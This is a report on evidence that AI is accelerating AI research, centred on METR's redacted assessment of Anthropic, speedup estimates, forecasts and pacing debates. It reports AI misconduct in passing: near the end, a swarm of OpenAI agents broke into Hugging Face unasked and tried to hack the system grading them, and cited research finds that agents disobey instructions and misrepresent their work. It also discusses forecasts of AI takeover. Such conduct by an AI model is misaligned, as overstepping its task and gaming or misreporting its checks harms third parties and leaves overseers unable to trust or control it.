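It is less clear how much of this carries over to AI research, where results can be harder and more expensive to check. A computer can cheaply check a formal proof and reject it if it is wrong, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. Testing a new way to train language models may require a large experiment, and the result can be ambiguous or fail to hold at a larger scale.

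Suppose one idea in a thousand is good. If each check costs a dollar, finding the good idea costs up to $1,000. Rank and colleagues put the low end of the price of renting an H100 at $2.50 an hour. At that price, a check that needs 1,000 chips for a week costs $420,000, and checking all the ideas costs $420 million. An AI researcher could avoid most of this expense by judging in advance which ideas to test. Finding a proof also takes some judgement of this kind, because there are far too many possible arguments to try them all. But in mathematics a model can learn this judgement from quick, reliable feedback, which large training experiments don't provide.

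METR (2026) found a similar divide in ordinary engineering work at AI companies. Agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, and did significantly worse when it wasn't. But easy verification isn't always enough. AI still hasn't clearly sped up progress in the CIFAR-10 contest, even though a run takes only about two seconds.

Parts of AI research are easy to check, including the code that runs calculations on chips. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, made one important piece of this code 23% faster. That shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by only 1%, because the rest of training took as long as before.

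## What outside inspectors found at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine scores for its unreleased models and other internal records that outsiders can't normally see. METR concluded that AI was the main reason the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. However, Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence before METR published its assessment on 5 November.

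### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team reviewed internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. METR says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that Anthropic also shared data on separate stages of training, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

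Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked to use the unreleased models nor used them. It worked from records and interviews. Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave more access than METR had expected. One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees, which let METR put models that were never released publicly on the same timeline as those that were.

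METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, in what Chan and Huamani said could be the largest such offering ever. That could have biased what the company chose to share in either direction, because fast progress attracts investors but also worries regulators. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their finding is less likely to reflect their expectations.

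Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR controlled the methods and conclusions and could tell readers when a finding depended on redacted material. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions, but it wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

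The redacted evidence might not settle the matter even if it were public. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

### How much faster the index rose

METR's main conclusion, which most of its team shared, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear goals and results that someone can check. The team would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

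Most of the numerical evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). In METR's main analysis, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the scale. Suppose one new model raises the score on an easy benchmark from 40% to 60%, and a later one does the same on a much harder benchmark. To compare the two gains, an analyst needs to know how much harder the second benchmark is. The larger the assumed gap, the faster recent progress looks. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives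 fitted the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low on its own index, which would exaggerate the later rise and favour a figure near 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do, and then the comparison could hide some of its real gains, which would favour a figure nearer 1.9.

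It also matters whether progress jumped once or is still faster than before. The public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived and an unchanged pace otherwise. But the unreleased models' scores kept climbing steeply afterwards, which makes a single jump less plausible. Mowshowitz says including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

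There could have been both a jump and a smaller lasting speedup. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump with Mythos Preview, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, matched the data quite well. The figure was 1.69 when the faster trend started ten weeks later, to allow time for the new model to affect research. dprkay suspects that the pace has doubled only recently and was closer to 1.5 times the earlier pace for much of 2026.

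| Analysis of Anthropic's index | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| dprkay, jump with Mythos Preview and a faster trend | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same with the faster trend ten weeks later | 1.69 |

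dprkay's charts also suggest that part of the recent pace is temporary. Anthropic's smaller models were improving by nearly 35 index points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models, and would soon overtake them if both trends continued. dprkay suggests that the smaller models are catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, a technique called distillation. That source of progress would run out once they had caught up.

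All the published estimates except METR's lowest show a noticeable acceleration, but few support an exact doubling. METR's estimate of "about twice" therefore depends partly on evidence that only its team and Anthropic have seen.

### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Read literally, this means that if the pace has doubled, AI has added 0.8 times the old pace and everything else 0.2. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI became the main one later. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The 80% figure is a subjective judgement with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

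The interviews suggest how AI could have had this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more. But two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one called it probably the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that appears in the published version only as a "redacted non-AI factor", so readers can't judge how well METR weighed it.

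The pseudonymous forum writer nostalgebraist proposes another cause, unrelated to AI labour, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. The industry-wide acceleration of late 2024, when developers began training reasoning models, came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not also begin improving about twice as fast until late 2025. AI agents were too weak to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's could have come from adopting the same training method on a large scale about a year later.

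This fits the public data well. Anthropic's acceleration can be real without speeding up the industry's frontier if the company was catching up with a pace that OpenAI had already reached. This explanation remains possible even with faster growth in training compute ruled out, because a better training method can raise scores without more compute. It is also consistent with Anthropic's faster pace lasting a year, since OpenAI's lasted too.

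METR would presumably answer that what started the acceleration need not be what sustains it. The distinction is reasonable, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI now sustains the acceleration. From the public evidence alone, nostalgebraist's explanation is about as plausible as METR's.

METR's statement about training compute does not cover the chips used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips as well.

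He uses Greenblatt's formula, with its weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Suppose AI multiplies the effective amount of labour by K. Each extra chip is now more useful, because there are more ideas to test on it. If extra chips cost the same as before, the best response is to multiply experiment compute by K too. The pace of research then rises by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

In proportional terms, labour accounts for 55% of this increase and compute for 45%. If METR's 80% figure covers both effects, AI labour directly accounts for 44% of the acceleration (0.55 × 80%), and extra experiment compute accounts for 36%.

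The split would change if Anthropic couldn't expand experiment compute so easily. Chips are scarce, and those used for experiments can't also train the next model or serve customers. If a tenfold labour uplift came with only a twofold increase in experiment compute beyond its earlier trend, AI labour's share of the combined credit would be four-fifths under the same formula. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, but this doesn't show how much of the growth went to experiments or how far it exceeded the old trend.

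The right way to assign credit depends on the question. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them worth more, AI indirectly caused the extra compute too. But Tadepalli's lower share is the relevant one for estimating how fast research would have gone with AI labour and no additional chips.

### Whether anything will slow it down

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so readers can't compare it with the models in which a shortage of compute for experiments caps progress.

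The interviews do mention one likely constraint, compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, quotes a researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". It also says METR expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Both could be right if Anthropic keeps adding chips. But progress made with a growing supply of compute wouldn't show that a software intelligence explosion could continue on a fixed supply.

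The cost of AI labour may become another limit. dprkay reads one of OpenAI's charts as showing that a researcher near the top tenth of AI use was consuming $7,500 of AI a day at list price by mid-August, about double the level five weeks earlier. dprkay guesses that the true cost to the company is a tenth of that, or $750 a day, which five more doublings would raise to $24,000. Companies can delay this by using AI less wastefully, but probably not for long if use keeps doubling every few weeks.

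In most of the work METR describes, AI still helps people do research. Staff reported early signs of AI working more autonomously in parts of model training. If that spreads, people may soon need to review and direct less of the work, and past trends would not reliably predict the next year.

### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra takes three steps to reach her estimate of a tenfold labour uplift. She has not seen the unredacted assessment, and she presents the figure as very uncertain.

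The first step allows for the growth in training compute. Suppose training compute normally supplies a share c of the growth in effective compute, and software supplies the rest. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then for the overall pace to double, software progress must speed up by

(2 − c) ÷ (1 − c)

This is 2.5 if c is one-third and 3 if c is one-half. Cotra widens her range to between 2 and 3 because both the doubling and AI's share of it are uncertain.

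The second step goes from software progress to labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and combine according to what economists call a Cobb–Douglas formula:

pace of software progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour must rise by the square of the increase in pace, which is why the uplift is large. Doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

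The equal weights matter a great deal. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the range from 4 to 9 becomes 3.5 to 7.4. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, as its share of research spending suggests, the range becomes 8 to 27. The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. Keeping the weights equal and using the more general formula from the discussion of compute limits gives the following labour uplifts:

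| Elasticity of substitution | Software progress 2× as fast | 2.5× as fast | 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.83 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12 |
| 0.71 | 5.2 | 11 | 22 |
| 0.5 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

If labour substitutes poorly for compute, a given acceleration needs much more labour, and with an elasticity of 0.5 no amount is enough. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against very poor substitution, provided that AI labour caused the doubling and experiment compute stayed on trend. Anyone confident that substitution is very poor should instead suspect that extra chips or some other factor caused much of the doubling.

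Extra chips would change Cotra's result more than anything in the table. If experiment compute rose in proportion to labour, as Tadepalli thinks it should have, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast would require a labour uplift of only 2 to 3 times, rather than the square of that speed-up.

In the last step, Cotra raises the required uplift from 4–9 to about 10, because ideas have been getting harder to find for several months while the number of human researchers has kept growing at the same rate.

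This requirement can be steep. For a rough calculation, suppose that the returns to research, r, are one, that twice the research input gives twice the progress, and that software efficiency would have tripled each year without the acceleration. After six months at twice the old speed, software is 3^0.5, or about 1.7, times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. Research input must then be 1.7 times larger to hold that pace. With Cotra's equal weights for labour and compute, and compute on trend, that takes three times as much labour, so the required uplift grows from 4 to 12. If software progress is three times as fast, the required uplift grows from 9 to 81 in the same six months.

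Her figure of 10 therefore best fits the lower end of her range or a shorter period of acceleration. An uplift of 81 is far above even the roughly twelvefold average that Anthropic's staff gave in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. If software progress really has been three times as fast for half a year, either ideas are not getting harder so quickly or researchers have had much more compute.

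METR's uncertainty about the overall pace also widens the range of possible labour uplifts. If training compute supplies half the growth in effective compute, an overall speedup of 1.3 requires software progress to be 1.6 times as fast, and a speedup of 3 requires five times as fast. Squaring these software figures gives labour uplifts of about 2.6 and 25, even before the last step. The public evidence isn't enough to determine whether the uplift is nearer 3 or 10.

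### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Whether progress has doubled also matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The version that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's account, Anthropic meets it if both of these conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
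- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Brinsa notes that Anthropic estimated in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

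The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

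METR's objection is fair, because when reasonable analyses of the same index range from 1.1 to 2.9, nobody can tell whether the true figure is 1.97 or 2.03. Anthropic's public statement was accurate about its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls an early warning threshold. Both can be true, because research can speed up a great deal before it produces a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

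In the same week, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its registration document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who compared METR's findings with the wording of the policy, thinks the company had already crossed it.

Her reading is plausible, but the two comparisons use different baselines. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If Anthropic went through a slow stretch in that period, which METR considers possible, the recent pace could be twice the average but less than twice the earlier maximum. But AI was already writing much of the company's code by late 2025. If it was also speeding up research by then, METR's baseline includes some of AI's contribution, and the recent pace would be more than twice what it would have been without AI.

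The second condition is also open to dispute. METR's guess of 80% would satisfy most readings of "plausible". Under Tadepalli's split, AI labour alone would have made progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and much of the rest would come from compute. The policy's wording, as Cotra gives it, doesn't settle how to count chips a company bought because AI had made its researchers more productive.

### What other companies have disclosed

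OpenAI has published two accounts of its own acceleration. In September 2026 it said its researchers were contributing code faster, running more experiments, and giving agents harder tasks, and that the agents were succeeding at them more often. It warned that overall progress would probably be slower than these measures suggest, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. Anthropic's code counts are hard to interpret for the same reason, since activity can increase faster than progress.

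In November OpenAI added measures of how much agents cost relative to human labour and how researchers divide their time. It also added an "OpenAI ECI", a capabilities index like the one METR analysed at Anthropic. An index measures research output more directly than lines of code do, although it has the same problems with scale and choice of models. The larger difference is that OpenAI chose and analysed its own measures, while METR controlled its own methods at Anthropic.

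Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve result concerns a single piece of code, so it shows little about the pace of the company's research overall. METR has piloted risk assessments with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but in early December 2026 METR's front page featured an assessment of internal research speedup only for Anthropic.

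## What experts and forecasters expect

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a small pilot survey about the speed of AI progress. The participants were eight experts, who had done technical AI research or forecast AI progress before, and ten superforecasters, who had excellent records of predicting world events (METR, 2025).

### A threefold acceleration by 2029

The main question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would make progress at least three times as fast. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, or a million-fold in all, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to match that in two years.

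The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought that improvements made after a model's main training were the part of progress most likely to accelerate, and that a large acceleration in the supply of computing power was unlikely. In a separate survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the capacity of the largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or about 17% a year.

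METR then asked how the answers would change if AI outdid human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. By the rules of probability, a forecaster whose estimate rises from 8% to 18% on the assumption that AI gets this good can't have thought that more than 44% likely (8 ÷ 18). This limit may not hold exactly for group medians, but the rise suggests that many superforecasters doubted AI would get that good.

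The experts and superforecasters would have learned little from high scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of day-long tasks, because many of them already expected AI to beat the human scores by 2027. One participant objected that the benchmark doesn't capture novelty and open-ended planning. The experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

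The two groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent these events.

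The medians could easily have come out differently, because there were 18 participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. The question also covered acceleration from any cause, so progress could triple without AI doing much of the research, for example through another change like reasoning models.

### A year of progress in five weeks

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that better software alone could fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into one year. Any growth in computing power would add to this. Forethought places its estimate between the views of people who doubt that such an explosion is possible and people who expect an extremely fast and long one. It concedes that the estimate relies heavily on guesswork.

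In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a more dramatic figure. They calculate that about a year and a half after AI takes over all AI research, a year's worth of progress at today's pace could take about five weeks.

In their model of the feedback loop, which starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, each doubling of software efficiency raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next takes about 76% as long. A tenfold increase in pace requires log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

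4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At ten times today's pace, 52 weeks of progress take 5.2 weeks.

Progress would reach this speed only at the end of the 17 months, when software would already be about 500 times as efficient as at the start. This speed also applies only to software. If chips account for half the growth in effective compute and stay on their previous trend, a tenfold speedup in software would make overall progress 5.5 times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at the old rate would take between nine and ten weeks.

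The calculation leaves out limits on compute and data. It also relies on three estimates of the returns to research, two of which have 90% ranges that extend below one. If returns were below one, progress would slow down instead.

Chan and colleagues don't give a date for full automation, but they think people should take seriously the possibility that it will come within a few years. They extend the recent trend in METR's time horizons to estimate that AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. A simple extrapolation gives an earlier date: if the time horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026 and doubles every 89 days, it passes 500 hours, or about three months of work, in summer 2027. But a model with that time horizon would succeed at only half of such projects, which falls short of automating them, so the later date may be more sensible.

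### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. The scenario's *Takeoff Forecast*, which explains how the group derived its dates, estimates that going from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human would take 19 years of ordinary research, with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years. AI that made research 25 times as fast would cut the 19 years to about nine months. The forecast is shorter, at four months, because the speedup would grow to 250-fold along the way.

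The group's dates have since moved later and then earlier again. At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, expected an "automated coder" in late 2029, meaning an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median up to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added evidence on coding uplift and company revenue, which made the forecast dates only slightly earlier.

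METR's assessment of Anthropic changed forecasts much more. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

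They interpret METR's findings to mean that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August even their most aggressive model run had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
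| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model simulates how automation feeds back into research under many different assumptions. To update it, the group discarded the runs that didn't match the observed speedup and took the median date of the rest. Requiring the runs to also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 makes the median date later, because it leaves the model less room for explosive growth.

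This procedure works well if the model is sound and events followed one of its less likely paths. But if the model gave the speedup less than a 4% chance because of a flaw in the model, the remaining runs may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for a flaw and reached no strong conclusion. The methods also share much of their evidence, including METR's report and Anthropic's own figures, so it isn't very reassuring that most of them point to 2027.

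In November, other people also moved their forecasts earlier. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

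### What the companies said they would build

OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it met the first goal, though its agents finish fewer than half of the delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced staff can solve. Whether this amounts to an intern depends on how reliable an intern has to be, and OpenAI both set the goal and judged the result.

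Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now only months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but asks for a more precise one with intermediate milestones and explains why this one was unlikely to come true.

### Why others expect slower or smaller effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting those products widely adopted. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric power, because their owners had to reorganise production around it. In February 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published a paper with colleagues on how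 reliable AI agents are. Chan and colleagues cite it among their evidence that AI systems still disobey instructions, misrepresent their work and fail at some tasks altogether.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest effects on most industries in the next few years, but a weaker reason to expect slow AI research, because AI companies can start using each new model to develop the next one almost immediately. Unreliable agents could limit AI's effects on both AI research and other industries, since people have to check the agents' work.

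Economists mostly expect AI to have a modest effect on economic growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. According to *AI Scales Cyberattacks Rapidly, Boosts Startups 1.9x*, they expected moderate to rapid AI progress by 2030 but only about one percentage point of extra GDP growth. If that lasted for a decade, an economy growing by 3% a year instead of 2% would still end up 10% larger than it otherwise would have been.

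In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replied to the AI Futures Project. He first endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with them. He notes that extra chips may explain part of Anthropic's speedup. He also argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Making AI better than top experts in every field may require data from those fields, which companies may be unable to collect quickly. He finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

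Chan and colleagues similarly argue that a model can test code changes quickly, but progress in biology may depend on laboratory results that are slow, noisy or expensive. The AI researchers interviewed by Forethought also named real-world data as a possible bottleneck, along with compute for large experiments and the time experiments take to run. They thought small experiments were limited mostly by the time it takes to code them, so AI should help with those first.

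Ramez Naam, a futurist who foresaw the fall in the cost of solar power and batteries, also doubts that self-improving AI will take off. He made his case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) in September, before METR's assessment came out.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities were mostly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own and a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, with what happened over the following 18 months or so.

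| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |
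| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Events they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

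He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of benchmark progress in percentage points, although an improvement from 2% to 4% is similar in size to one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, though it underestimated revenue. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By November, however, the same group thought the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

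Forecasts of this acceleration are harder to score. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimates are that the pace doubled and that AI caused 80% of the increase, which implies a factor of about 1.8, well above his range. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase, its contribution would be a factor of 1.24, within Greenblatt's range. His forecast was probably too low, but the public evidence doesn't establish that.

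Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy than about benchmark scores. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. So people who underestimated benchmark scores may still be right to expect slow economic change. Their errors are also weak evidence about whether AI progress will speed itself up, since a steady trend can be faster than people expected without accelerating.

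### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Some of these forecasts seem to conflict only because they concern different events. OpenAI could meet its March 2028 goal of an AI researcher that works under human supervision even if there is no superhuman researcher by the AI Futures Project's date. An economist can expect one extra percentage point of GDP growth by 2030 and also accept that AI research will be automated before then. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* reports that 53% of machine-learning researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 thought an intelligence explosion at least 50% likely. But the survey question was about technological progress in general becoming more than ten times faster within five years because AI did most research and development, which is a much broader claim than faster AI research.

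In METR's pilot, the experts and superforecasters seemed to disagree about how society would respond to the same acceleration. Their written reasons show that this was partly because they pictured different levels of AI ability. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could match people across most kinds of work, while the superforecasters were split on this. Asking how society would respond to a specific AI ability instead would show how much the two groups actually disagree.

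Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project do disagree about facts. If both gave a 70% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, they could still disagree about whether it would then match top experts in every other field before the year ends. A 70% chance of that second step gives a 49% chance of both events, while a 10% chance gives 7%. The second step depends on whether skill at AI research carries over to work where good data are scarce and feedback is slow, which METR's assessment of Anthropic didn't test. People at a July 2025 workshop, described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), also disagreed about how far automation could go within AI research itself. Doubts about that would lower the first 70% too.

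## How speedup forecasts lead to opposite views on pacing

People who expect a sharp speedup in AI research disagree about what to do. Some want AI companies to slow down, some want them to stop, and some think either would be too risky for the United States. People who expect little speedup are divided too, because a forecast supports a policy only when combined with other premises. In each argument below, the premise about speedup is in italics.

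### A request for the means to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. *AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and it is hard to predict how much that will speed up progress.*
2. Capabilities could start to improve faster than people can learn to understand or control the systems.
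3. Society may therefore need to buy time, but competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.
4. Nobody yet has the technical and legal tools for slowing everyone down together.
5. So the US government should support an international effort to develop them.

Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down at that point. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

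The statement treats speedup as uncertain, which helps explain why so many people could sign it. Someone who gives a sharp acceleration a one in ten chance can accept that premise, and so can Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction in a comment beside his signature. But the statement gives no guidance on when to use the tools. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted AI companies to start designing them voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

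### Amodei's case for slowing now

Amodei signed the July statement and went further on 12 September. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gives two reasons for slowing down, and only one of them is speedup. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and they also tried to hack the system that was grading their work. His argument can be put this way:

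1. *Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI helps to build the next generation of models.*
2. A more capable swarm that was just as badly misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months.
3. An extra year or two of work on alignment, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.
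4. If companies slow down together, they can do this work without giving up their commercial advantage or the US lead.
5. So companies should limit how fast capabilities improve, while continuing to train new models.

The claim about speed went beyond the public evidence available in September, including Anthropic's August risk report and the scores of public models. METR's November assessment supported the claim much better, but only for Anthropic.

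The Hugging Face incident would be worrying at any pace of AI progress, because the misbehaviour has already happened. Speedup mostly affects how soon a more dangerous version could follow. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is based on progress having doubled in speed, the same swarm would be 12 to 24 months away at the old pace, which is still not long.

Amodei's argument depends more on what companies would do with the extra time. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. In his view, studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong.

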